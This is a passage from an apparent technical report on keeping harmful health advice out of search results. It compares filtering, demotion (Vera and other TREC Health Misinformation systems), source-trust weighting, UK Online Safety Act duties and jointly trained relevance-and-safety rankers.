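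Filtering out a passage also removes any good it would have done. A page that recommends drinking bleach as a cure would do almost none. Advice to take ibuprofen for a burn would do much more, and it endangers only a few readers. Filters therefore suit material that is illegal, or dangerous for nearly every reader.

### What a filter can see

Engineers can filter the whole collection, the candidates for a particular query, or the finished answer.

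Filtering the collection means keeping a page out of the index or out of all results. Nobody is waiting for an answer at this stage, so reviewers can read the whole page, look at the rest of the site and consult a doctor or lawyer. But they don't know what people will ask or which sentences the software will quote. A reviewer would have rightly approved the University of Utah's page on seizures, but the dangerous snippet would still have appeared.

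A filter on the candidates runs after the first search, so it can use the query to treat the same passage differently for different questions. A description of the penny challenge is a reasonable result for a parent who searches for "outlet challenge dangers" but a terrible one for a child who asks for a challenge to do. However, the filter usually gets passages cut from their documents, without headings unless engineers supply them separately. It must also judge hundreds of passages while the user waits, which favours small, fast models.

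A filter on the finished answer checks the exact words the user will read or hear. Because there is only one text to check, the system can use a slower model and compare a quotation with its source page. That comparison could have caught the seizure snippet, while the danger of the penny challenge was clear from the answer alone. Google seems to run a check like this on AI Overviews, judging by the hidden ones Hu and colleagues found. When an answer fails the check, the system has to find another or show none, and refusing to answer has its own drawbacks.

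### A curated health collection

The clearest evidence for filtering the collection comes from TREC 2021. A University of Waterloo group, separate from the team that built monoT5, put together smaller collections of higher-quality pages. The group ran plain BM25 with the same short queries on these collections and on the full web collection. The table gives the compatibility scores that Clarke and colleagues report for the full collection and for the best curated one, which was meant to contain credible health documents.

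| What BM25 searched | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Full web collection | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Curated collection (the run WatSAE-BM25) | 0.164 | 0.123 |

Curation raised the helpful score by about a third and cut the harmful score by about 15%. The relevance reranker mt5 had almost the same gap between helpful and harmful scores (0.043, against 0.040 for the curated search), but both its scores were higher. A designer who cares more about avoiding harm than about finding every good page would choose the curated collection, which also needs no neural network at search time.

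The group's other three automatic runs over curated collections also did better than the full web on both measures, with helpful scores from 0.132 to 0.147 and harmful scores from 0.109 to 0.119. But all the runs share the same 32 topics, so they are not independent confirmations.

Most of the harm remained. One likely reason is that credible sites also publish wrong or outdated advice. Another is that the measure gives the most weight to errors from excellent sources, so excluding quack websites but keeping hospitals' mistakes removes the errors that count least.

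On the full web, with nothing removed, using full questions instead of short queries lowered BM25's harmful score as much as curation did, but it barely raised the helpful score. Curation's main advantage in this comparison was therefore that it brought up more good pages.

A curated collection also has gaps. Someone who asks whether WD-40 helps with arthritis may find no page about it on any reputable medical site, and the search will then return general pages about arthritis. TREC's scoring is lenient about this because it ranks a useless page above an incorrect one. But a reader who gets no answer may switch to a search engine without the filter.

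### Filtering by a quality score

A classifier that recognised good health pages could save a lot of work reviewing sites by hand. Schlicht, Magnossão de Paula and Rosso (2021) tested one in *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021*. They used its scores to rerank pages rather than remove them, but a filter would need the same kind of score.

Their quality estimators were language models trained on expert reviews of health news. The models estimated whether a page met four criteria:

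- It adequately discusses the costs of a treatment.
- It puts numbers on the benefits.
- It compares the treatment with existing alternatives.
- It explains whether the treatment is available.

An ideal page would have a probability of 1 on all four. The researchers scored every page by its similarity to this ideal and merged this ranking with those from BM25 and an embedding search. They lacked the computing power to search the whole web collection, so they used 10,000 pages per topic and compared the results with their own BM25 run on the same pages.

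In the run with the least harm, the harmful score fell by only about 2%, from 0.1043 to 0.1018, while the helpful score fell by about 19%, from 0.1341 to 0.1090. In the official results that Clarke and colleagues published, the loss of helpfulness was about 12%, still several times the reduction in harm.

Schlicht and colleagues concluded that the four criteria were probably a poor way to judge these pages. The criteria describe good journalism about new treatments. A hospital page that tells readers to hold a burn under cool water has no reason to discuss cost, while a company selling a useless supplement may give its price, claimed benefits and availability. Filtering by this score would have removed some of the best pages instead of only ranking them lower.

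### Passages that spoil a model's answer

*Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Oh and Thorne, 2023) gives a different reason to prefer removal. The paper examines Fusion-in-Decoder, a model that read up to 100 retrieved passages and wrote a short answer. The model processed each passage separately, alongside the question, and then combined the results without any record of their order. Moving a bad passage from third place to eightieth therefore changed nothing as long as the model still received it, so only removing it helped.

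Oh and Thorne tested the model on 2,539 questions from a public dataset, first giving it one passage known to contain the answer and then adding others. Adding four random passages changed 2.0% of its correct answers. Adding four passages that looked relevant because they shared many words with the question, but did not contain the answer, changed 15.9%.

They then used real search results, adding the passages one at a time to find where a correct answer turned into a wrong one. With all 100 passages from one retrieval method, the model gave the exact reference answer to 52.5% of the questions. Removing the passages that turned the answer wrong, and those that came next while it stayed wrong, raised the figure to 61.8%. With two other retrieval methods, the gain on the same questions was only two or three percentage points.

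This procedure required the correct answers in advance, which a working system does not have. Oh and Thorne therefore trained three classifiers to distinguish passages that fixed an answer from those that spoiled one. The classifiers were right 74% to 76% of the time, but about 77% of the test passages were helpful, so labelling every passage helpful would have done at least as well. Selecting passages by how much attention the model gave them did not work either. With stricter cut-offs, accuracy on the top 20 passages fell from 50.2% to 46.6%.

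Some of the apparent damage came from the scoring. Oh and Thorne read 100 cases in which an answer had supposedly gone wrong and found that 51 of the answers were acceptable but missing from the dataset's list of correct answers. When they used language models to judge whether answers meant the same thing, there was still a gap of about nine points between the model's accuracy with all the passages and its best accuracy along the way.

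"Damaging" here means that a passage made the model's answer wrong, though the passage itself could be true and completely safe. The argument for removal also depended on a model that ignores the order of passages, and Oh and Thorne warned that it might not carry over to large language models, whose answers change with that order. The classifiers' failure is more relevant to safety filters. Removal can help a great deal when someone knows which passages to remove, but passages that have all passed a relevance search can be very hard to tell apart.

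### Near misses, warnings and missing context

A filter lets through passages just under its threshold, like the folk remedy in the seizure example. Lowering the threshold catches more of them but also removes more good passages.

The number of mistakes depends heavily on where the filter runs. Suppose a hypothetical classifier catches 95% of hazardous passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a collection of a million passages, 1,000 of them hazardous, it would remove 950 hazardous passages and 9,990 harmless ones. Its recall (the share of hazardous passages it catches) is high, but its precision (the share of removed passages that are hazardous) is only about 9%.

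Hazards are much more common among the top results for risky health questions. If 300 of 1,000 such candidates are hazardous, the same classifier removes 285 of them and only 7 harmless passages, for a precision of about 98%. This favours filtering the candidates on risky topics over running a classifier across the whole web. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the error rates stay the same. Oh and Thorne's experiment suggests they could get much worse among passages that all look like good answers.

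In some of those mistakes, the classifier will take a warning for bad advice. A weighted ranker may still show the warning lower on the page, but a filter deletes it, and the reader loses text that could have corrected a false belief. The page promoting that belief may pass the same filter if it uses milder language.

Some text is safe on its page but dangerous when excerpted. Filtering the collection can't fix this because the page has nothing wrong with it, and blocking the page would remove the correct version of the advice. Checking the excerpt against the page would work better. The software could then restore the heading or choose another excerpt, and the page would stay in the results.

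### What UK law asks of search engines

Search companies make some of these decisions under legal duties. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to assess the risks on their services and to have proportionate systems for protecting users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends measures in its Codes of Practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying with the duties they cover. A company can use other methods if it records how they meet the duties and takes particular care to protect free expression and privacy.

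For most illegal content, Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a consolidated draft from June, allows a search company either to remove the content from results for UK users or to rank it lower. When designing its system, the company should consider how much illegal content the web address hosts, users' interest in any lawful material there, and how severe the harm could be, including to children. A long lawful article with one illegal comment beneath it could therefore stay in the results, but there is little reason to keep a site that hosts almost nothing lawful.

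The Codes also do not require illegal content to appear below other results when nothing else is relevant to the search, or when the search is so specific that the illegal content is reasonably the most relevant result. Someone who types the exact title of an illegal video could therefore still see it as the first result. Lower ranking mainly protects people who would otherwise come across such material by accident.

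For known child sexual abuse material, the Codes call for removal. Every general search service, whatever its size, should obtain a list of web addresses from an expert body and make sure that UK users don't encounter the content at those addresses through search results. The body must have arrangements to check addresses before adding them, review them regularly and remove any that no longer belong. A whole domain goes on the list only if it is entirely or predominantly dedicated to such material. When an address comes off the list, the search company should normally restore it to search results quickly. These rules meet both conditions for a good filter, because the material has no legitimate audience and people with the right expertise identify it.

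A newer measure covers intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) would have search engines with more than 7 million monthly UK users compare images and videos with a database of digital fingerprints (hashes). A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash can also match an altered copy but produces more false matches.

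The amendments let the company decide how to balance precision and recall. It should consider the risk on its service, the share of false matches and how well it can catch them. It should review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasons. Human moderators should check an appropriate proportion of matches. Even when an image matches, the amendments refer back to the general rule, so the company may still rank it lower instead of removing it.

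Children get stronger protection. Section 29 of the Act, in the part headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, requires systems designed to minimise the risk that children of any age encounter "primary priority content", which covers pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Large search engines should use a safe-search setting to filter out this content for users they have determined to be children, according to techUK's *Ofcom publishes Protection of Children Codes of Practice and guidance*. Ofcom proposed in 2024 that children should not be able to turn the setting off (*What should services do to mitigate risks*). The children's Code for search services came into force on 25 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force*).

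A setting like this lets a company remove content from children's results while adults can still find it. How well it works depends on how well the company can tell which users are children, and many people search without logging in.

Ofcom research published in 2024 found that major search engines could take people to content glorifying self-harm in a single click, and that coded search terms made this more likely. A filter that relies on a list of obvious words will miss such searches. Computer Weekly's *Self-harm and cyberflashing added to online safety offences list* (July 2026) reported that self-harm was now among the Act's priority offences, so companies must reassess that risk.

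The Codes also ask large search engines to prominently display a 24-hour helpline and links to support in the results when people search for information about suicide. In the original version, Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2025), this measure covered only suicide. The June 2026 draft extends it to self-harm.

Some of these rules are not yet in force. The search Codes that Ofcom issued on 24 February 2025 already included the general rule on illegal content and the removal of listed abuse addresses. Ofcom expected the measure on intimate images to take effect in autumn 2026, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to prepare. On 16 November the government laid further amendments before Parliament, including changes to both search Codes (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*,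 2026). Either House can object within 40 days, according to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026). If neither does, the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they could not have been in force by early December. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) expects full implementation of the Act by mid-2027.

These duties do not cover most of the bad answers described earlier. A misquoted first-aid list and wrong advice about diet and pancreatic cancer are not illegal, nor are they content that search engines must filter for children. Google's own snippet policies go further than the Act in this respect.

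Evidence of the Act's effects is limited and not encouraging so far. At a House of Lords hearing in November 2026, the chair cited a report in which Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). That finding covers children's exposure online in general, so it does not show whether search engines' filters worked. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, writes that supporters consider enforcement too timid, while critics object that the Act's design causes too much lawful content to be removed.

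## How well does moving harmful passages down the ranking work?

A system can demote a suspect passage, moving it down the ranking instead of removing it. Demotion produced the best results of any method in the TREC health-search experiments, but those results depended on having the correct medical answers. When most of the answers were wrong, the same method did worse than a plain word-matching search.

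### Why demote instead of remove?

A demoted page stays in the results, so people can still scroll down and find it. Someone might want to know what a supplement's promoters claim, for example, to argue with a relative who believes them.

Demotion also does less damage when the harm model is wrong. In the seizure example, a filter deleted the first-aid page because the model misclassified its warnings as bad advice. A weighted score with λ = 0.2 would only have moved the page from first place to fourth out of five, where a reader of the list may still see it. But a voice assistant reads out only one passage, so its users would miss the page either way.

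Demotion only reorders passages, so if every passage found is harmful, a harmful one still comes first. Suppose the search had found only the list without its heading and the folk remedy, with harm scores of 0.60 and 0.45. A weighted score would put one of them on top, whatever the weight, while a filter at 0.4 would leave nothing to show. Searches are most likely to find only harmful passages when the question is about an odd remedy that few reliable sites discuss.

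### How Vera works

The best-documented demotion system is Vera, from the University of Waterloo team that built the relevance reranker monoT5. According to *Vera* (2021), the paper that introduced it, the team's best run at TREC 2020 beat the second-best run by 68% on the main measure. Pradeep and Lin (2024), in *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, describe how it works:

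1. BM25 finds 1,000 candidate pages for a yes-or-no question.
2. MonoT5 gives each page a relevance score, r. In some versions duoT5, which compares pages in pairs, then refines the order.
3. A stance model reads the question and the page. It estimates the probability that the page's answer is "yes" (t) and the probability that it is "no" (f). Any remaining probability goes to a third label, "weak".
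4. The system mixes the relevance score with a score for how well the page's stance fits the correct answer.

If w is the weight on relevance, the final score is

$$s=w\,r+(1-w)\times\begin{cases}t-f & \text{if the correct answer is yes}\\ f-t & \text{if the correct answer is no}\end{cases}$$

The stance model was trained on judgements that TREC assessors made in 2019. It estimates only what a page recommends, so the correct answer must come from another source.

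The table shows the calculation for "Should I apply ice to a burn?", where the correct answer is no. The pages and their scores are invented.

| Page | r | t | f | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 0.95 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-remedies page that recommends ice | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Hospital page that warns against ice | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
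| General page on burns that doesn't mention ice | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

Ranking by relevance alone puts the bad advice first. At w = 0.95, stance has only a small weight, but the two relevance scores are so close that the hospital page moves to first and the home-remedies page falls only to second. At w = 0.5, the home-remedies page drops to last, below a page that doesn't answer the question. TREC's scoring method gives this order a better score.

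### Results with and without the correct answer

Vera's two best runs in TREC 2021 both used w = 0.5. Clarke and colleagues report that these runs had helpful scores of 0.297 and 0.299 and harmful scores of 0.038 and 0.042. On the same questions, BM25 had a helpful score of 0.130 and a harmful score of 0.123. Vera also beat a run in which people searched for correct pages and put them at the top (0.264 helpful, 0.055 harmful), although the searchers had limited time and did not rank pages by credibility.

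The Vera team had the organisers' correct answers for these runs and used them twice. They first reworded each question as a statement that agreed with the answer, which by itself lowered monoT5's harmful score to 0.093. Adding the stance model lowered it to 0.038. A run that left relevance out of the final score had a slightly lower harmful score (0.031), but its helpful score fell to 0.247.

A team from the University of Santiago de Compostela also used the answer, but the harmful scores of those runs ranged from 0.123 to 0.166, no better than BM25's. Having the answer was not enough because a system also has to identify which pages agree with it, and Vera's stance model seems to have been much better at this.

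Without the answer, no team came close. The best automatic runs had a gap between helpful and harmful scores of about 0.04, compared with 0.259 for Vera. One of them came from the University of Geneva, whose system Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, describe. It retrieved 10,000 pages per question and ranked them in three ways:

- **Usefulness:** language models trained on MS MARCO judged how relevant each page was.
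- **Supportiveness:** models trained to check claims against Wikipedia and scientific papers judged whether each page supported the treatment. The system took the majority view among retrieved pages as the correct answer and used a list of credible sites to break ties.
- **Credibility:** a classifier used signs such as readability, links from other sites and the amount of design code on the page, along with the list of credible sites.

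The Geneva system merged these rankings with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each page the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over all the rankings. It scored 0.137 for helpful results and 0.095 for harmful ones, compared with 0.122 and 0.144 for the track's BM25 baseline. Its harmful score was therefore about a third lower than the baseline's, and its helpful score was slightly higher. MonoT5 had a higher helpful score (0.195), but its harmful score was above the baseline.

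This way of merging rankings limits how far a page can fall. For example, a page with wrong advice that ranks first for usefulness and credibility but 5,000th for supportiveness scores 0.033, so it stays ahead of a page that ranks 40th on all three, which scores 0.030. The researchers also tested the parts of their system separately. One supportiveness model had a harmful score of only 0.009 by itself, and one usefulness model had a wider gap between helpful and harmful scores (0.053) than the full system (0.042). They picked out these models after seeing the results, which makes the models' scores look better, but merging the rankings clearly lost some of the individual models' performance.

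### Predicting the correct answer

In 2022 the organisers stopped giving teams the answers and made predicting them a separate task. It had 50 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them was "yes". The Vera team ran their stance model on the 50 pages that monoT5 ranked highest and predicted "yes" if the average probability of "yes" was higher than that of "no".

Vera performed poorly. NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* report an accuracy of 68%, when always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Vera answered 84% of the "yes" questions correctly, but it answered "yes" to 48% of the "no" questions.

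The table compares Vera with other methods. The last two rows come from tests that Pradeep and Lin ran after the competition, and the others are official results from Clarke and colleagues.

| Method | "Yes" questions answered correctly | "No" questions answered "yes" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result from a search engine | 96% | 72% | 62% |
| Vera, using 50 pages | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| Quick manual search on Google | 76% | 8% | 84% |
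| GPT-3 | 76% | 4% | 86% |
| Average of GPT-3 and Vera | 80% | 4% | 88% |
| Two researchers using Google | 88% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, explaining before answering | 88% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4, explaining before answering | 96% | 8% | 94% |

The two methods that rely only on search results answer "yes" far too often. Two likely reasons are that most pages about an unproven remedy come from people who recommend it, and that monoT5 ranks pages higher when they agree with the query. In the user study in *Understanding and mitigating bias in online health search*, participants who used search engines to answer medical questions also tended to overestimate how well treatments work. But the person who did the quick Google searches avoided most of these errors, spending an average of 28 seconds per question according to NIST.

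The GPT models answered from what they had learned in training, without seeing any retrieved pages. Pradeep and Lin gave them eight example questions from the 2020 track, each with a short explanation leading to the answer. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain before answering raised its accuracy from 86% to 94%, matching the two researchers' own accuracy. Current models would probably do at least as well on similar questions.

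The organisers chose questions that they could settle with "yes" or "no" from a credible source, but search engines also get harder ones. Many treatments help some patients and not others, and a model's training data may not cover a new drug. Vera also could not have demoted the dangerous passages in the incidents involving "had a seizure now what" and the child who asked for a challenge, because neither request has a yes-or-no answer to predict.

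### What happens when the answer is wrong

The 2022 search results depend heavily on the predicted answer. All the Vera runs in this table used w = 0.95, and the scores come from Clarke and colleagues.

| Ranker | Wording of the question | Source of the answer | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5 | Original | None | 0.276 | 0.194 |
| MonoT5 | Reworded to fit the answer | GPT-3 | 0.331 | 0.126 |
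| Vera | Original | GPT-3 | 0.320 | 0.116 |
| Vera | Reworded to fit the answer | GPT-3 | 0.341 | 0.117 |
| Vera | Reworded to fit the answer | GPT-3 and Vera | 0.350 | 0.089 |
| Vera | Reworded to fit the answer | GPT-3, reversed | 0.148 | 0.287 |

Rewording the question and adding the stance model each cut the harmful score by 35% to 40%, but using both cut it no further than the stance model alone. Replacing GPT-3's answer with the combined prediction did lower the score further, from 0.117 to 0.089. The combined prediction was right on only one more of the 50 questions than GPT-3, so a few topics probably account for much of that improvement.

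Pradeep and Lin later repeated the test with GPT-4's answers and got 0.353 for helpful results and 0.089 for harmful ones. With the true answers, the scores were 0.360 and 0.080, so most of the harm that remained with GPT-4 would have remained even with perfect answers. It presumably comes from pages whose stance the model misclassified and from topics with too few good pages to fill the top ranks.

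For the last row of the table, the team reversed GPT-3's answers, so that only 14% were right. Vera then promoted the pages it should have demoted. It did worse than BM25 on both measures, and worse than monoT5 with the same reversed answers. NIST found that 31% of the top ten pages were incorrect and 34% were correct in a similar reversed run, compared with 15% and 64% when Vera used GPT-3's actual answers with the original questions.

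Any system that predicts answers will sometimes get one wrong, and at 94% accuracy it does so for about one question in seventeen. Everyone who asks one of those questions is likely to get worse results than if the system had not tried to demote anything, and the average score does not show this.

One remedy is to demote less when the answer is uncertain. In 2022 another Waterloo group did this by multiplying each page's monoT5 score by

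$$\frac{2}{1+e^{\alpha d}}$$

Here d is positive when the page disagrees with the predicted answer and negative when it agrees. Its size is the strength of the page's stance multiplied by the strength of the prediction, and α controls the severity of the demotion. If α is 0.2 and a page disagrees with a strength of 3, the page keeps 28% of its score when the prediction also has a strength of 3, and 91% when the prediction is weak, at 0.3.

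*UWaterlooMDS at the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track* (Vakili Tahami, Zhang and Smucker) reports that this method lowered the harmful score from 0.209 to 0.153 and raised the helpful score from 0.217 to 0.242, even though the group's predictions were right for only 66% of the questions. This is good evidence that demotion can work despite errors in the predictions. A filter that deleted every page disagreeing with the predictions would have deleted the correct pages for about a third of the questions.

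### How many pages to rerank

Demotion can only reorder the pages that the first search found, so reranking more of them should help. A University of Copenhagen team tested this at TREC 2020, using news pages about COVID-19 and the organisers' correct answers. The team reordered the top 100 or top 200 results, by stance alone or by page credibility alone. These compatibility scores come from *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*.

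| Ranking | Helpful score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| First search, not reranked | 0.407 | 0.145 |
| By stance, top 100 | 0.374 | 0.126 |
| By stance, top 200 | 0.387 | 0.109 |
| By credibility, top 100 | 0.347 | 0.089 |
| By credibility, top 200 | 0.339 | 0.083 |
| By relevance, stance and credibility equally, top 100 | 0.410 | 0.139 |

Ranking 200 pages instead of 100 cut the harmful score by 14% when the team ranked by stance and by 8% when they ranked by credibility, probably because the extra pages included some safe ones that could replace harmful ones. The results also became somewhat less relevant, because pages further down the list tend to fit the question less well. On a separate measure of usefulness alone, both 200-page rankings scored slightly lower than the 100-page ones.

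Combining all three scores did little to reduce harm. The equal mix lowered the harmful score only from 0.145 to 0.139, and didn't lower it at all when the team started from a different first search. Every Copenhagen run had a higher harmful score than the median TREC submission that year. The team's stance model may have been part of the problem, since it was trained on general news articles and headlines, not health advice.

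Reranking too many pages is also risky, because it can lift harmful pages from the bottom of the list to the top. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues in Geneva, whose system reranked 10,000 pages, suggested reranking only the top 10% in future. That would be 1,000 pages, the same number as Vera uses and five times as many as Copenhagen's larger set. The best depth probably depends on how accurate the harm model is, because each extra page is another chance for a mistake.

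### Learning which sources to trust

A system may be able to predict the answer to a question from websites that have been right before. Zhang, Vakili Tahami and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trustworthy Web Sources to Derive Correct Answers and Reduce Health Misinformation*, used health questions with known answers to learn which sites were trustworthy. They then predicted the answers to the 2021 TREC questions from what those sites recommended, and promoted pages that matched the predictions.

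The predictions were right 76% of the time. The gap between helpful and harmful scores was 0.129, three times the best automatic result in the original competition (0.043) but only half of what Vera achieved with the correct answers. Unlike a simple majority vote, the approach can prevent a hundred supplement shops from outweighing a few reliable medical sites, if the system has learned to give the shops little weight.

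The method was less accurate on the 2022 questions, where Vakili Tahami and colleagues tried four versions and got accuracies from 54% to 70%. The original method assumed that every question asked whether a treatment helps with a condition, and it picked out sentences containing words like "effective" and "dangerous". Such words are less useful for some of the new questions, such as "Can mosquito bites make you sick?" The versions that used monoT5 to choose the text did better (64% and 70%) than those that kept the word list (54% and 56%). The drop in accuracy may therefore have come mostly from how the system selected text from pages, rather than from how it assessed sites.

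A cruder approach assigns trust by type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used fixed multipliers for journals, blogs and other sources. In their test, which counted the top five results for each of ten queries, misleading documents still filled 14 of the 50 places, down from 16.

That is a small gain for a test that favoured the method. The researchers wrote the ten misleading documents themselves and labelled them all as AI-generated text or user posts, which have some of the lowest multipliers. These documents probably stayed near the top because there weren't enough good alternatives. For example, a misleading user post with a similarity of 0.80 and a multiplier of 0.40 scores 0.32. It still ranks above a journal article on a related subject with a similarity of 0.30 and a multiplier of 0.95, which scores 0.285.

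Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that anyone who knows about the multipliers could attach a trusted label to misleading text and avoid the penalty. In their tests, falsely labelled documents were harder to push down than honestly labelled ones. The multipliers could also become self-fulfilling. In another test, the system adjusted them after each query, but only for types of source that had appeared in the top five. Blogs, user posts and AI-generated text never appeared there, so their multipliers never changed, and even a reliable blog could not have earned more trust.

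Weighting passages by trust in their source fails when the system misquotes a trusted source. Suppose a search engine multiplies relevance by 0.90 for a university hospital and by 0.50 for a blog. The hospital's seizure list, quoted without its heading, has a relevance of 0.92 and scores 0.83. A nurse's blog post with correct first-aid steps has a relevance of 0.90 and scores 0.45. The multipliers increase the dangerous list's lead from 0.02 to 0.38.

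Learning how much to trust a site from its record would not solve this problem, because a method that checked whole pages would have counted the University of Utah's seizure page in the site's favour.

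## Can a ranker be trained for relevance and safety together?

Engineers can train a ranker for two goals at once, and online shops already do, but in the best-documented cases the second goal was commercial. Researchers have also trained AI search agents to be both useful and safe. This training greatly reduced harmful answers, mostly by changing how the agents handle harmful requests rather than which passages they choose.

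### Why train for both at once?

A description of the penny challenge is a suitable result for a worried parent but not for a child who wants a game. A classifier that reads only the passage must give it the same harm score in both cases. A cross-encoder also reads the query, so it can learn to rank the passage high for the parent's query and low for the child's if its training data include both kinds of example.

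This alone does not require a single model, because a separate harm model can also read the query, as Vera's stance model does. But engineers then have to calibrate the two scores before combining them. A jointly trained ranker produces a single score, which only has to put the passages in the right order.

Joint training can also make use of ties in the relevance labels. In the five-passage seizure example, the list without its heading scored slightly higher for relevance than the first-aid steps, but a human assessor would probably give both the top grade. With a weighted score, the safety term still has to outweigh that difference, whereas a jointly trained ranker can learn from safety labels to put the first-aid steps first without contradicting any relevance label. Mahapatra and colleagues give this as a general reason for training on several labels, since coarse relevance grades allow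 more than one correct ranking.

### How a ranker learns from pairs

A common training example consists of a query and two passages, one of which has a better label. If passage $i$ should rank above passage $j$ and the ranker gives them the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

Suppose the first-aid steps should rank above a definition of epilepsy. The loss is 0.31 if the steps score 2 and the definition scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Training adjusts the ranker to reduce the average loss, so pairs in the wrong order have the most influence. Passages with equal labels are not paired.

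Some rankers also weight each pair by how much the NDCG score would change if the two passages swapped places, so mistakes near the top of the list count most.

### Three ways to add safety

The simplest way to train a ranker for both is to merge relevance and safety into one label per document. For example, a harmful document could get −1 and every other document its relevance grade from 0 to 3. The TREC preference order is also a merged label. The ranker then trains on these labels as usual. Whoever writes the merging rule decides every trade-off before training, such as whether a useless document should rank above a harmful one.

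The second way keeps the labels separate and adds up two losses, one for relevance pairs and one for safety pairs:

$$c_{\text{rel}}+\lambda\,c_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the relevance labels rank the folk remedy above the page on when to call an ambulance, and the safety labels rank it below. Let $d$ be the remedy's score minus the ambulance page's score. If this were the only pair, the total loss would be $\log(1+e^{-d})+\lambda\log(1+e^{d})$, which is smallest when $d=-\log\lambda$. The remedy therefore ends up 0.69 ahead when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 0.69 behind when $\lambda$ is 2.

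The two passages tie at λ = 1 no matter how dangerous the remedy is, because an unweighted pair records only which passage should come first. Engineers can correct this by giving more weight to pairs that involve severe harm.

A variant of the weighted sum picks one label at random for each training step. On average this has the same effect, but in the first test by Mahapatra and colleagues it was less steady and usually gave worse results.

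The third way sets a limit on the safety loss:

$$\min_\theta\; c_{\text{rel}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

Here θ stands for the ranker's adjustable parameters and ε is the limit. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ that changes as training proceeds:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=c_{\text{rel}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl(c_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

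Training adjusts the ranker's parameters to reduce $L$. Whenever the safety loss exceeds the limit, λ rises by μ times the excess, where μ is a step size that engineers choose.

Suppose ε is 0.31, the loss for a pair in which the safer passage scores one point higher. Let μ be 5 and let λ start at 0.

1. The ranker starts with a safety loss of 0.51. The excess is 0.20, so λ becomes 0 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.0.
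2. After more training with this weight, the safety loss is 0.37. The excess is 0.06, so λ becomes 1.0 + 5 × 0.06 = 1.3.

If the loss then falls to 0.29, which is within the limit, the method Mahapatra and colleagues tested resets λ to zero. A more common method lowers λ gradually, here to 1.3 − 5 × 0.02 = 1.2. In both methods, engineers choose a limit and the training procedure finds the weight.

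The limit applies to the training loss, not to how often a harmful passage ranks first. That rate changes only when passages swap places, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly. *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives* (Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter, 2021) describes a remedy from earlier work on classifiers. The remedy adjusts the model with a smooth loss but updates the multiplier with the actual rate.

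The limit covers only an average over all queries, as YouTube's guardrails do. With standard methods, a separate limit for each query would require one multiplier per query, which Kumar and colleagues call impractical for large datasets. Limits for whole topics, such as first aid or medicines, would require far fewer multipliers.

### Evidence from web and product search

Mahapatra and colleagues compared these methods on Microsoft web-search data, a Yahoo dataset and about 10,000 queries from an online shop. The extra labels for the Microsoft data were clicks, time spent on a page and two page-quality scores. The shop's labels included purchases, brand appeal and whether a product could arrive within two days, but none of the extra labels was about safety.

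The weighted sum and the constraint both at first beat the more elaborate methods, which the researchers had expected to do best. The researchers scored each method on how good a range of trade-offs it could reach on new queries. On the Microsoft data with two goals, the constraint scored 0.97 and the weighted sum 0.96. With three goals, they scored 0.88 and 0.84. The constraint was also slightly ahead on the shop's data, but the differences are too small to decide which method a safety system should use.

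A live test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, showed a clearer difference. In *No More Tuning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first trained a ranker only to predict purchases and recorded the loss it reached. They then trained it on a second goal, using a multiplier to keep the purchase loss from rising. The table shows changes from a ranker trained only for orders.

| Training goals, in order of priority | Orders | Sales value | Relevance |
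|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, relevance (staged) | +0.26% | +0.15% | +0.72% |
| Orders, relevance (hand-set weights) | −0.35% | −0.13% | +0.42% |
| Orders, sales value (staged) | −0.05% | +0.57% | −0.24% |
| Orders, sales value, relevance (staged) | −0.04% | +0.49% | +0.51% |

Staged training improved relevance more than hand-set weights did, without losing orders. The comparison used only one set of weights, so better ones might have done as well. Despite the paper's title, the researchers still had to tune learning rates for the model and the multiplier in their offline tests.

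In the third row, relevance fell when the ranker was trained only for orders and sales value. A goal left out of the objective, including safety, can therefore get worse while the others improve. TREC's relevance rerankers had the same problem with harm.

A search engine could train its ranker in stages, with safety first, but the outcome would depend on how finely it labelled harm. If the labels reproduced the exact harm scores in the seizure example, the ranker would learn in the first stage to order passages strictly by safety, and the definition of epilepsy would come first. If the labels were just "harmful" and "not harmful", the ranker would learn only to rank the misleading list and the folk remedy below the other three passages. The second stage could then order those three by relevance and put the first-aid steps on top.

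### The parallel with language models

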